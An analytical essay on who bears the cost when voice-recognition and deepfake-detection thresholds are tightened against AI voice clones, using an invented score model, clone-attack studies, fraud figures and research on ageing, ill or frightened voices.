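# Who bears the cost when safety thresholds are tightened against AI-enabled attacks

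## How a threshold decides who is turned away

Banks, public services and AI companies use automated checks to decide which people and requests to let through. A bank compares a caller's voice with an earlier recording, a government website compares a selfie with a passport photo, and an AI company scans requests for signs of misuse. In most of these checks, software scores each attempt and the operator sets a threshold, the score at which the check switches from accepting to rejecting. Software that copies voices and faces gives operators a reason to tighten the threshold, which means moving it so that fewer attacks pass and more legitimate users fail.

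In *Frustration With Voice Changes*, an undated piece for the charity Ataxia UK, Beth describes how her bank's voice recognition security check failed to recognise her both times she tried it. She has ataxia, a disorder of coordination that can affect speech, and the pitch and clarity of her voice keep changing. She complained to the bank, arguing that an equality impact assessment would have caught the problem and led to an alternative for disabled customers.

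Beth does not say when she first recorded her voice for the bank or how strict the bank's voice check was, so we cannot tell from her story whether a looser threshold would have let her in. Her story still raises the question of who bears the burden when an operator makes a check stricter to keep attackers out.

### Scores and the two errors

A voice or face check begins with enrolment, when the system takes a recording or image at sign-up to compare with later attempts. Customers who sign up for Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* repeat the phrase "My voice is my password" until the bank has at least three strong recordings. Software reduces the recordings to a set of numbers called a template. When the customer next calls and says the phrase, the software makes a new template, computes how similar the two are, and accepts the caller if the similarity reaches a set threshold. Greg Fiumara, a fingerprint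 researcher at the US standards institute NIST, explains in the institute's *A Tale of Two Errors* that anyone can unlock a phone if its threshold is too low, but the owner will struggle to unlock it if the threshold is too high.

Biometric checks need a threshold because a voice, unlike a password, never comes out the same way twice, and microphones and phone lines add noise, as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explain. HSBC tells customers that its voice check still works when they have a cold or sore throat, but that it will use another method if a severe illness affects their voice. Slow change is harder to handle because the enrolled voice sample stays the same while the speaker's voice changes. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies, lists this among the economic harms of speech technology: voices change with age or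 health, accuracy falls as the enrolment gets older, and false rejections lock people out of their accounts.

The caller usually can't tell which of these has happened. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6199715*, a 2026 decision by the British body that settles complaints against banks, concerns Miss P, who passed Santander's voice check in March 2025 and failed it on 3 April. Staff heard crackling and suspected her landline. In the service's *DRN-5929733*, Mr N blamed his regional accent for a failure at the bank first direct. The ombudsman saw no evidence for that and thought poor reception a likelier cause, relying partly on an explanation from the bank that she could not share with him. Fiumara was able to identify the cause when an airport face scanner kept rejecting him. He got through at a kiosk where less light reflected off his shaved head.

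Any such check has a false acceptance rate, the share of attacks or impostor attempts it lets through, and a false rejection rate, the share of legitimate attempts it turns away. Engineers also speak of false match and false non-match rates, which strictly refer to single comparisons, whereas acceptance and rejection rates refer to a whole transaction that may include several tries. The two pairs of terms mean nearly the same thing when a single try decides the outcome.

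What goes into the count matters. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the rules by which an industry body certifies login technology, define the false rejection rate as

false rejection rate = (legitimate transactions that end in rejection, or in which every try fails to produce a usable sample) ÷ (all legitimate transactions)

A caller whose voice the system cannot capture counts as a false rejection, but a customer who never reaches enrolment does not. Testers report a separate failure-to-enrol rate for people the system tries and fails to enrol. Even that rate may miss someone like Mr S in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6253088*. Halifax told him he was not eligible for voice recognition and would not say why. The ombudsman accepted this, remarking that the technology does not suit every customer.

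The false acceptance rate in the FIDO tests is measured with "zero-effort" impostors, who each present their own voice, face or finger as if it were someone else's. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard behind these definitions, likewise excludes people who deliberately try to subvert a system. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* therefore uses three rates for phones: one for random strangers, one for people who mimic the owner, and one for spoofs such as recordings and masks. A system with a false acceptance rate of 0.01% against strangers can have a far higher rate against voice clones, meaning synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person.

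### Why moving the threshold trades one error for the other

A small invented model makes the trade visible. Suppose that scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, that ordinary impostors average 0, and that typical legitimate users average 5. The check accepts any score at or above the threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) stands for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, then

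false acceptance rate = 1 − Φ(*t*)

false rejection rate = Φ(*t* − 5)

Raising *t* lowers the first and raises the second, whatever the starting point. It changes where the operator cuts the curves but not the curves themselves.

| Threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | about 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | about 2.8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | about 10% |

Each step down the table cuts false acceptances to a tenth, but it stops fewer additional impostors than the step before and turns away more additional customers. The numbers depend on the base rate, the share of all attempts that are attacks. Suppose 1,000 of a million calls come from impostors. At a threshold of 2.33, the check lets through about 10 impostors and rejects some 4,000 customers. At 3.09, it lets through 1 impostor and rejects 28,000 customers. Moving to 3.72 stops, on average, less than one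 more impostor and turns away about 72,000 more customers. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, but a percentage alone doesn't show how many impostors are stopped or how many customers are turned away.

To reduce both errors at once, an operator has to pull the two curves apart, with a better algorithm, a better microphone or a fresher enrolment. Published limits show how much separation regulators and platforms expect. NIST requires a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and advises a false non-match rate under 5%. The model fails that advice, since at 3.72 it rejects 10%, and no choice of threshold will rescue it. Legitimate users would have to average about 5.4 instead of 5. Android specifies 1 in 50,000 for false acceptance and 10% for false rejection, which looks like a quite different bargain but works out, on the same bell curves, at about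 5.4 again. (NIST's figures cover faces, fingerprints and irises. Its guidelines bar voice comparison altogether.)

Real scores don't follow bell curves this neatly, so the bell-curve model probably understates the errors. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked AI models that read both text and images to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two photographs were to show the same person. For their best model, on one of two benchmarks, the average scores of matching and non-matching pairs were 4.5 standard deviations apart, averaged over demographic groups. If the scores followed bell curves, a threshold halfway between the two averages would reject about 1.2% of matching pairs and accept about 1.2% of non-matching pairs. In the actual results, the two error rates were equal at 5.1%. Real systems seem to produce more scores far from the average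 than bell curves predict, and a strict threshold turns away the people whose scores fall far below the average for matching pairs.

According to NIST, operators usually choose thresholds that produce few false matches, because a false non-match can often be corrected by trying again or using another method. In the invented model, a typical user fails one try in ten at a threshold of 3.72. If a second try were independent of the first, only one user in a hundred would fail both, and an impostor's chance of being accepted would rise only from 0.01% to 0.02%.

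The weak point is the assumption that repeated attempts fail independently. A bad line may clear up by the next call, but a lasting change in the voice lowers the score on every attempt, and Beth's second attempt failed like her first. For someone in her position, the argument depends entirely on the fallback, the other way to get through after an automated check rejects a caller. Lloyds and HSBC both offer security questions, and NIST requires an alternative that does not use biometrics. Miss P eventually got a security code after visiting a branch.

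### Three kinds of check

The checks discussed so far use matching, which compares a person with a sample they enrolled earlier. A rejection by one of these checks means only that the attempt did not look or sound enough like that sample. It is not by itself evidence of fraud, and the customer can still prove who they are in another way.

A deepfake detector scores audio or video on whether it is synthetic, and a liveness check tests whether a face or voice comes from a live person rather than a recording, mask or synthetic copy. Unlike matching, neither requires enrolment. A false rejection here means the system has taken a real person for a fake, which is worse for a bank customer to hear than a request to try again. A wrongly rejected customer is a false negative in matching, because the system missed a true match, but a false positive in deepfake detection, because the system raised an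 alarm about real speech. Many detectors also reverse the scale, so a high score means "probably fake" and tightening means lowering the threshold.

Detectors of fake voices also trade false alarms against missed fakes. In *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), researchers reset detectors' thresholds, without retraining, so that men and women would face the same rate of false alarms. The rates evened out, at about 3.75% for both sexes in one configuration, but the detectors caught fewer fakes. Where the training data were mostly female voices, the share caught fell from 97–99% to 84–92%. When the fakes came from a different kind of attack than the one used to set the threshold, the false alarm rate rose above 70%.

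HSBC tells customers that its systems will detect a recording as well as recognise an impostor's voice. With both checks in place, a genuine caller has to pass two thresholds in a single call and can fail at either. Adding a detector to an existing voice check therefore makes the whole process stricter, even if the original threshold stays the same.

AI companies run a third kind of check, which classifies requests. The model itself, or a filter in front of it, judges how closely a message resembles misuse, such as a request for help with breaking into a computer network. Declining a legitimate request is called a false refusal. Users don't enrol for this check, and it often doesn't involve their identity. A security engineer testing an employer's network and an intruder attacking someone else's may type the same sentence, and then no threshold can separate them, because the text doesn't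 contain the facts about the sender that distinguish them. More context would help, as a clearer microphone helps a voice check, but the user may have no way to prove it. Many refusals also come from the model's training rather than from a filter with an explicit numerical threshold, though developers can still make the model more or less cautious by changing its training.

### Why the equal error rate is not what users meet

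Researchers usually summarize the performance of voice checks and deepfake detectors with the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. In the invented model, that threshold is 2.5, and both error rates are about 0.6%. A bank that buys this system and runs it at 3.72 will reject 10% of legitimate attempts, about sixteen times the advertised figure. The advertised figure is accurate, but it applies to a threshold the bank does not use.

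Other summaries that average over all thresholds can also hide how many genuine users a strict threshold rejects. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compares two systems for verifying speakers. One scored 0.975 out of 1 on a common summary measure, the area under the curve that plots correct acceptances against false ones. With its threshold set to let through 0.1% of impostors, it accepted only 45.3% of genuine attempts. The other system accepted 94.9% at the same false match rate. Strict thresholds lie far out in the tail of the impostor scores, where a small shift changes whether many genuine users are accepted but barely affects an average over the whole range.

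Even an operator who wants equal errors has to choose a threshold beforehand and keep to it, whereas testers find the equal error threshold afterwards, on data where they already know which samples are genuine. For this reason, *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for testing audio deepfake detectors, uses plain accuracy at a single threshold as its main measure.

*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) reports on a speech deepfake detector that had an equal error rate of 0.21% on the kind of data used to set its threshold. On a second collection of real and fake speech, its equal error rate was 11.2%, which looks mediocre but usable. With the original threshold carried over, as it would be in practice, the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in the second collection. The average of that rate and the share of fakes it missed was 39.5%, so it must have missed only about 0.3% of the fakes,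 an excellent result if judged only by attacks stopped.

The same difficulty affects comparisons between groups of users. *InterBias-SV* (2026), a study of speaker verification, points out that calculating an equal error rate for each group amounts to using a separate threshold for each group. It recommends comparing false acceptances and false rejections at one common threshold chosen on other data. This is closer to how deployed systems run, since NIST requires a fixed threshold and considers a different one for each demographic group unfeasible. In the invented model, a user whose scores average 4 instead of 5 has an equal error rate of 2.3% instead of 0.6%, a difference that is easy to overlook in a results table. At the common threshold of 3.72, the system rejects the same user 39% of the time.

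## What a stricter threshold gains against AI-enabled attacks

So far the invented model contains only ordinary impostors, who average 0 while typical customers average 5. That leaves a wide gap in which to place a threshold. A voice clone closes most of the gap, because the attacker builds it from recordings of the customer. Suppose that clones average 4.5, with the same spread as everyone else. Then

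share of clones accepted = 1 − Φ(*t* − 4.5)

| Threshold | Ordinary impostors accepted | Clones accepted | Typical customers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | about 98% | about 0.4% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | about 92% | about 2.8% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | about 78% | about 10% |

Moving from the loosest of these thresholds to the strictest cuts the number of ordinary impostors who get in by 99%, but the number of clones by only about 20%. If all 1,000 attacks in the million calls used clones, the strictest threshold would stop about 200 more of them than the loosest and turn away about 96,000 more customers, or roughly 475 customers for each additional clone stopped. That is many more attacks than tightening stopped in the original example, because the loosest threshold there already stopped all but 10. But nearly 800 clones would still get in. To stop 90% of clones, an operator would need a threshold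 of about 5.8, which would reject typical customers 78% of the time.

Allowing a second try lets in most typical customers who fail the first, but it also helps attackers. If attempts are independent, a second try at a threshold of 3.72 raises a clone's chance of getting in from 78% to 95%. Even with a single try, a clone of a typical customer gets in more often than a real customer whose scores average 4, who gets in 61% of the time.

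All of this depends on the clones' average of 4.5, which is made up. If they averaged 2, the same tightening would cut the share that pass from 37% to 4%, and a strict threshold would be a good defence.

### How close real clones come

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three free programs, using 20 minutes of each speaker's real speech. Two of the programs turn text into speech, and the third converts one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. They describe the verification systems they evaluated as commercial, but the one they name is ECAPA-TDNN, a published research design that they trained themselves, so the results don't come from any particular bank's system. With its threshold set at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, as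 in the last row of the table, clones from the three programs still passed 43%, 56% and 83% of the time.

On the invented model's scale, those pass rates correspond to average clone scores of about 3.5, 3.9 and 4.7. The assumed average of 4.5 is therefore close to the best of the three but too pessimistic for the other two.

The matcher's threshold can't be tightened much further without rejecting real speakers. According to Hong and colleagues, two genuine recordings of one speaker typically have a raw similarity score of 0.6 to 0.8. Clones from the best program averaged 0.68, so a threshold strict enough to stop about half of them would fall within the range for genuine recordings.

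All the clones in the researchers' test were made from 20 minutes of clean speech, which is easy to find for a politician or a podcaster but much harder to find for most bank customers. According to the researchers, one of the programs needs only half a minute to two minutes. But because the test didn't include clones made from such short recordings, the pass rates may overstate what an attacker can do with a voicemail greeting.

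A different test gave less alarming results. *SVeritas* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2025) tests voice matchers against noise, poor phone lines, ageing voices and several kinds of attack. In its synthetic speech test, both recordings in a pair use the same speaker's voice, and the matcher should accept the pair if both are real and reject it if one is synthetic. With clones from a generator called CosyVoice, the best of five matchers had an equal error rate of 0%, two had 6%, and the other two had 24% and 26%. Two other generators gave nearly the same results. In the invented model, clones averaging 4.5 would produce an equal error rate of 40%, so all five matchers were better at separating clones from real speech.

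One of the matchers at 6% was an ECAPA-TDNN, the same design that let through 43% to 83% of the clones made by Hong and colleagues. The threshold probably explains part of the difference. Baali and colleagues report equal error rates, which assume a threshold chosen with hindsight, whereas Hong and colleagues fixed theirs beforehand against ordinary impostors. The generators in *SVeritas* also date from 2022 to 2024, and the recordings came from an echo-free studio collection, in which two real samples of one person probably match unusually well. In a separate part of the benchmark, background noise and room echo raised ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate against ordinary impostors from about 6% to about 16%. A threshold that stops clones in a studio might therefore reject many genuine callers on a bad line.

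The test is also small. Its percentages move in steps of about 1%, which suggests around a hundred pairs of each kind. A matcher could score perfectly on a hundred pairs and still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. The matcher with the perfect score had an equal error rate of 35% against FakeBob, an attack that alters a recording using only the matcher's output as a guide.

American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. The two experiments support the narrower conclusion that a stricter matching threshold is a weak defence against good voice clones. How good the clones are depends on the generator, how much speech the attacker has, and the matcher.

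### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

An operator can also add a second check. Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* that most current defences combine a voice matcher with a separate detector of synthetic speech. The current version of NIST's rules, which cover faces and fingerprints but not voices, requires some services to detect injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds fake media straight into the software instead of holding it up to a camera, according to *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* (2026), from the trade site Biometric Update. A draft of that version also tightened the required false match rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, which Biometric Update attributed to better technology and alignment with other standards. In the invented model, that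 change raises the threshold from 3.09 to 3.72, and 78% of clones still pass.

How much a detector adds depends on whether it has been trained on the kind of fakes it will face. Hong and colleagues trained one on clones from their three programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% when tested on new speakers with clones from the same programs. The rate rose to 24.84% on a set of 326 clips, about half of them real and the rest from eight other generators. With so few clips, the second figure could easily be 7 percentage points too high or too low, but the drop in accuracy is far too large to be chance.

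Other changes hurt the detector much less. Although it was trained on Mandarin speech, its equal error rate was only 3.5% and 4.6% on two collections of English speech. Background noise raised the rate to 16%, but training on artificially degraded recordings brought it down to 2.6%. Developers can prepare for noise because they know roughly what it will sound like, but they can't train on the output of generators that don't exist yet.

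The equal error rates understate the problem for a bank that wants to reject few customers. Suppose the bank sets its detector to reject 1% of genuine callers. If scores follow bell curves, a detector with an equal error rate of 0.83% then catches about 99% of fakes, while one with a rate of 24.84% catches about 17%. To catch 90% of the unfamiliar fakes, the bank would have to reject about 47% of genuine callers. The bank can measure how many genuine callers it rejects, though that rate may also change when genuine speech differs from the training data. At the 1% setting, it could catch anywhere between 17% and 99% of fakes, depending on which generators the attackers choose.

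Simon King, a professor of speech processing at the University of Edinburgh, considers unseen generation methods the hardest problem in detecting fake speech. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) explains that detectors have difficulty with unseen generators even when the speech they produce is not very good. Developers usually train a detector on known fakes, which makes it too specific to the programs that produced them. An alternative is to model genuine speech closely and treat any departure from it as suspect. Researchers have had some success with this, although the best such system on two standard tests still used fakes in its training. King also expects attackers to develop tools for evading detectors. Current detectors mostly pick up small flaws in the sound wave, and misleading a detector is easier than producing speech with no detectable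 flaws.

### Fraud outside the reach of a threshold

Voice checks can only stop attacks that go through them. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began counting AI-related complaints separately in its report for 2025. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the center's total recorded losses of $20.9 billion.

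| Type of fraud in complaints that mention AI | Reported losses, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million |
| Business email compromise (criminals pose as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment) | $30 million |
| Fake technical support | $19 million |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million |
| Fraudulent job applicants | almost $13 million |
| Cloned voice of a relative in distress | over $5 million |

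People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints and bore 39% of the losses.

These totals are rough. The center counts a complaint only if the person filing it mentions AI, and the FBI acknowledges that the figures may be too low, as iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports. Victims of a convincing fake may never realize it was fake. Others may blame AI wrongly, or may mean a chatbot-written email rather than a cloned voice. Business email compromise cost $3 billion in all, according to an IC3 brochure, so complainants linked only about 1% of it to AI. American Banker cites a Deloitte estimate that generative AI enabled $12.3 billion of US fraud in 2023. That is about 14 times what complainants attributed to AI two years later, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

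For a bank deciding on a threshold, the kinds of fraud matter more than the total. About 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, in which criminals persuade the victim to send the money. If the victim phones a bank that checks callers' voices, the voice is the real customer's, and a well-functioning check should accept it. The same is true of a grandparent who pays because a cloned voice begged for help. The loss figures don't measure how often criminals use cloned voices to get past a bank's own voice check, though journalists did so in 2023, according to American Banker.

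In the largest recent case, the attackers succeeded without having to pass a biometric threshold. In February 2026, the chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. The chairman then received a phone call in which the callers used AI to clone the voice of a senior partner at a prominent law firm. The chairman believed the request and told the finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to China and Hong Kong. This account comes from Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources. Both banks declined to comment.

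The fraudsters took €95 million. Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, who helped it recover about €53 million. Some €36 million is still missing, according to the sources. (The amounts leave about €6 million unexplained.)

The cloned voice was used to deceive a person, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests that any software compared it with an enrolled sample. The chairman himself gave the order, so even a perfect check of his identity would have let him through. A detector on his phone might have raised an alarm if it could recognise that particular voice generator. Calling the lawyer back on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud whichever generator was used. Attention to the payments themselves did help, and it turned nobody away because of their voice.

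### The case for tightening all the same

Some attackers lack 20 minutes of clean speech or a good generator. The weakest of the three programs that Hong and colleagues tested produced clones equivalent to an average score of about 3.5 in the invented model. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 cuts the share of those clones that get through from 88% to 41%. Crude clones, simple impressions and chance attempts by strangers get through even less often. A bank that has seen mostly crude attacks could reasonably decide that a stricter threshold is worth having, at least until those attacks improve.

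Supporters of stricter checks also argue that the checks deter criminals. Jim Mortensen, who advises banks on fraud at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that combining voice or video with other signals "ups the level of difficulty for the fraudster". That seems right, and criminals who need more speech, better software or more attempts may look for an easier target. But that target may be another route into the same bank, such as a call to its staff.

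Little evidence shows how much a stricter threshold deters AI-enabled attacks. In an American Banker survey of 125 executives at banks, credit unions and payment companies in March and April 2025, a third reported deepfake attacks and said they had adjusted their processes in response. The survey does not show how many of them tightened a threshold or whether attacks fell afterwards.

A strict threshold makes it hard for the bank to use the warning that a failed attack could otherwise give, because the check also rejects many real customers. With 1,000 clone attacks in a million calls, the check at 3.72 rejects about 460 customers for every clone it rejects, so staff who treated each rejection as a sign of fraud would be wrong nearly every time.

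The better argument is that tightening adds to other defences. Suppose the bank also asks for a one-time code, which attackers get past one time in ten. If the two checks fail independently, tightening the voice threshold from 2.33 to 3.72 cuts successful clone attacks from about 98 in 1,000 to about 78. That is a fifth fewer, the same proportion as without the code. But the absolute gain shrinks as the other defence improves. Tightening stops about 200 attacks per 1,000 without the code and only about 20 with it, while the voice check turns away 96,000 more customers either way.

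## Who voice checks reject more often, and why

Suppose that, alongside the typical customers who average 5, the invented model has a second group of customers who average 4.5, with the same spread, and that the bank holds everyone to the same threshold. Then

false rejection rate of the second group = Φ(*t* − 4.5)

| Threshold | Typical customers rejected | Second group rejected | Gap in percentage points | Second group's rate ÷ typical rate |
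|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | about 0.4% | about 1.5% | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| 3.09 | about 2.8% | about 7.9% | 5.1 | 2.8 |
| 3.72 | about 10% | about 22% | 11.7 | 2.2 |

Whether tightening the threshold makes this check more uneven depends on the measure. The gap between the two groups' rejection rates grows tenfold, while the ratio of those rates falls by almost half. The ratio of acceptance rates, however, shows the check becoming more uneven, because the second group gets through 99% as often as typical customers at the loosest threshold but only 87% as often at the strictest.

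If the second group makes a tenth of all genuine calls, its share of the rejected callers falls from about 30% to about 19% under the strict threshold. The share falls only because so many typical customers now fail as well. A bank that looked only at this share might conclude that the strict threshold was fairer, even though callers from the second group now fail more than one call in five, up from one in 67.

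For a decision about tightening, the gap is usually the better guide, because a bank can turn it into a number of people. Out of every 1,000 calls from each group, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest turns away about 96 more typical customers and about 200 more from the second group. (The gap doesn't widen forever. It peaks at 20 points at a threshold of 4.75, halfway between the two averages, and then narrows as the check rejects nearly everyone.)

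### Changed voices and unusual voices

A group can score low for two reasons. Its members' voices may have changed since enrolment, so the stored samples no longer match them. Or their voices may be stable but unlike those the matcher was trained on, so it is worse at telling them apart. Re-enrolment can help with the first problem but probably not the second.

The clearest evidence about changed voices comes from people treated for mouth cancer. Thienpondt, Speksnijder and Demuynck (2023), in *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment*, studied recordings of 57 Dutch patients. Each patient read the same two short texts, recorded with the same equipment, in the month before surgery, some weeks after surgery, some weeks after radiotherapy, and six and twelve months after surgery. Sixty healthy people of similar age and sex read the texts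 once. The matcher was trained on celebrities' speech, with no special training on patients.

Before surgery, the patients' two readings were about as similar to each other as the healthy speakers' were. The patients sounded less like they had before treatment after surgery, and even less so after radiotherapy, though the amount of change varied greatly between patients. Larger tumours were associated with larger changes. Over the following year, the patients' voices partly returned to how they had sounded before surgery.

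The researchers then cut the recordings into five-second pieces, compared pieces of one text with pieces of the other, and applied one fixed threshold.

| Recordings compared | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before surgery only | 0.73% | 4.26% |
| Before and after surgery | 4.08% | 4.03% |
| Before surgery and after radiotherapy | 7.48% | 3.97% |

The false acceptance rate hardly changed. Treatment made the patients' voices less like their own earlier voices but no more like anyone else's, so the harm fell entirely on the patients, who were falsely rejected more often.

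The table probably understates how often a patient who enrolled before treatment would be rejected. Its second and third rows pool recordings from two sessions, so some comparisons are within the same session, and these are easy to match. If they made up half the genuine comparisons and failed at the pre-surgery rate, comparisons across sessions would have failed about 7% of the time after surgery and 14% after radiotherapy.

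The threshold was also very loose, letting in about 4% of strangers. If the scores follow bell curves, a threshold that let in 0.1% would reject these patients about 14% of the time before surgery and, if they had enrolled before surgery, about 60% of the time after radiotherapy. This is a large extrapolation from 57 patients, but it gives an idea of how much a strict threshold could magnify the effect of a changed voice.

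The same matcher had no such trouble with unusual voices. When Thienpondt and colleagues compared two recordings from a single session, the similarity was slightly higher at every stage of treatment than among healthy speakers. This suggests that someone who enrolled after treatment would do about as well as anyone else if their voice then stayed the same, but it often wouldn't, because voices partially recover over the following year.

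Tayebi Arasteh, Weise and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of speech pathology on automatic speaker verification*, tested unusual voices on a much larger scale, with 3,849 German speakers, 2,102 of whom had a speech or voice disorder. They were concerned about privacy, because patients are hard to keep anonymous if software can easily recognise their voices. The equal error rate was 3.1% for healthy adults, 2.9% for adults with dysarthria (poor control over the muscles used for speech), 3.1% for adults with impaired speech after surgery on the jaw or face, and 2.4% for adults with voice disorders. The matcher's ability to tell speakers apart depended very little on how well a speech recogniser could identify their words.

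In one comparison, children with cleft lip and palate had an equal error rate of 7.8%, against 5.7% for healthy children recorded with the same type of headset. But another group of children with the condition, recorded with a different headset, had a rate of 5.3%. Something other than the cleft, perhaps the recording conditions, must explain at least part of the difference.

The adult results may not hold for banks. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained a separate matcher for each group, so the matcher for people with dysarthria was trained on other people with dysarthria. A bank's matcher has probably been trained on few such voices. The healthy adults were also much younger, 24 on average compared with about 61 for the patients. Each test used only 17 speakers, and the 20 repetitions reshuffled largely the same people, so the small advantage for people with voice disorders may not be meaningful.

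Most importantly, the study probably provides little evidence about how changes in a voice over time affect recognition. The recordings of people with dysarthria average about a minute and a half per speaker, roughly the time it takes to read the 108-word text once, so the enrolment and test samples probably came from the same reading for most speakers. But Beth's voice keeps changing. A matcher might recognise her well within one phone call and still fail to match that call to a recording from last year.

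*InterBias-SV* reports a much worse figure for dysarthria, an average equal error rate of 32% on a collection of dysarthric speech. But that average covers twelve models, including five general-purpose speech models that weren't trained to tell speakers apart. Those five models' average error rates across all the benchmark's experiments ranged from 33% to 42%. The benchmark's healthy speakers also come from a different collection, so the effect of dysarthria can't be separated from the effect of the recordings.

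I'd put more weight on the Dutch study here, because its matcher had learnt only from general speech and still coped with the patients' altered voices within a session. Unusual voices may still cause trouble in severe cases, or when a condition makes speech vary from one sentence to the next. (Detectors of synthetic speech have no enrolled sample to compare with, so a stable but unusual voice may be a bigger problem for them.)

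### Growing older after enrolment

Every customer's voice changes over time. In *VoxKnesset*, Marmor, Zulti and colleagues (2026) collected 2,307 hours of speeches by 393 members of the Israeli parliament, recorded between 2009 and 2025. They compared each speaker's later recordings with an enrolment from their earliest year. For their strongest matcher, the equal error rate rose from 2.15% with no gap to 4.58% after 15 years.

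That seemingly small difference could matter a lot at a strict threshold. *VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which genuine speakers' scores fell over time while impostors' scores held steady. If the same is true of the Israeli politicians and their scores follow bell curves, a threshold that lets in 0.1% of strangers would reject about 17% of genuine attempts at first and about 39% after 15 years.

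Only 47 of the 393 politicians have recordings that span more than ten years, so the later figures are based on few people. Marmor and colleagues also acknowledge that recording conditions in the parliament probably changed over the period, so part of the increase may be due to new microphones rather than ageing.

Ai and colleagues followed 293 people who post videos online, using weekly recordings over up to 17 years. With the best of seven matchers, the equal error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9% over ten years for English speakers, and from 10.5% to 13.7% over only four years for Mandarin speakers.

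They also tracked similarity scores for ten English and ten Mandarin speakers, using the ECAPA-TDNN matcher. The average score fell below 0.5 after about ten years in English and about eight in Mandarin. A bank that had set its threshold at 0.5 would by then be rejecting roughly half of these speakers' attempts. Yet the matcher's equal error rate for all the English speakers rose only from 4.1% to 5.4% over ten years. This rate doesn't reflect most of the decline because its threshold moves down with the scores. Twenty speakers are too few to show how fast scores would fall among a bank's customers.

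These findings concern people who grow older after enrolling, so they don't mean that voice checks reject old people more often. Someone who enrols at 75 starts with a fresh sample. In the data from Ai and colleagues, the equal error rate over ten years rose least for speakers over 60, from 2.8% to 3.1%, and most for speakers in their forties, from 2.6% to 4.2%. But only ten speakers were over 60, and software estimated the ages.

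Baali and colleagues compared age groups without looking at change over time. These are the equal error rates for RedimNet, the matcher they describe as the most consistent across groups, on recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection:

| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Teens | 13.8% | 4.5% |
| Twenties | 3.7% | 6.6% |
| Thirties | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| Forties | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Fifties | 2.9% | 1.4% |
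| Sixties | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Seventy and over | 1.6% | 8.9% |

Baali and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that speakers over 60 consistently do worse than younger ones. Women over 70 have the lowest error rate among women, and men in their sixties do much better than men in their twenties. Teenage girls have the highest error rate. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since only 17 speakers were women over 70, and the oldest group of women in a second collection has only two.

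The averages in *InterBias-SV*, which also uses Common Voice, do not rise steadily with age either. On compressed phone-quality speech, the middle age group had a slightly higher equal error rate than the oldest group, and the youngest had the lowest.

Older customers may still fail voice checks more often in practice, because they may have enrolled longer ago and are more likely to have had an illness or operation that altered their voice. Those are reasons to look at how long ago a customer enrolled and at their health, rather than at their date of birth.

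### Raised and frightened voices

Voices also change within minutes. People speak louder and articulate differently in noisy surroundings, which is known as the Lombard effect. Baali and colleagues tested this with 54 speakers. For women, ECAPA-TDNN had an equal error rate of 1.05% when both recordings in a pair were ordinary speech, 0.99% when both were Lombard speech, and 2.5% when there was one of each. For men, the corresponding rates were 0.56%, 0.57% and 1.68%.

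All six matchers did worse in the mixed test, as one would expect if the difficulty is the change in speaking style rather than the unusual style itself. The impostor pairs in that test still had a single speaking style, so the increase in errors comes mainly from lower scores for genuine pairs. If the scores follow bell curves, the change for women corresponds to a rise in false rejections from about 6% to about 20% at a threshold that lets in 0.1% of strangers. A customer who enrolled at home and calls from a railway station may be rejected more often for this reason.

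Fear could matter more, because a customer who has just discovered a theft may well be frightened when they call the bank. *InterBias-SV* reports results for actors speaking neutrally and with several emotions. The average equal error rate was 8.3% when both enrolment and test speech were neutral, and 25.6% when enrolment was neutral but the test speech was fearful. Anger had the next highest rate, at 23.8%, while the rate for calm speech was 13.6%.

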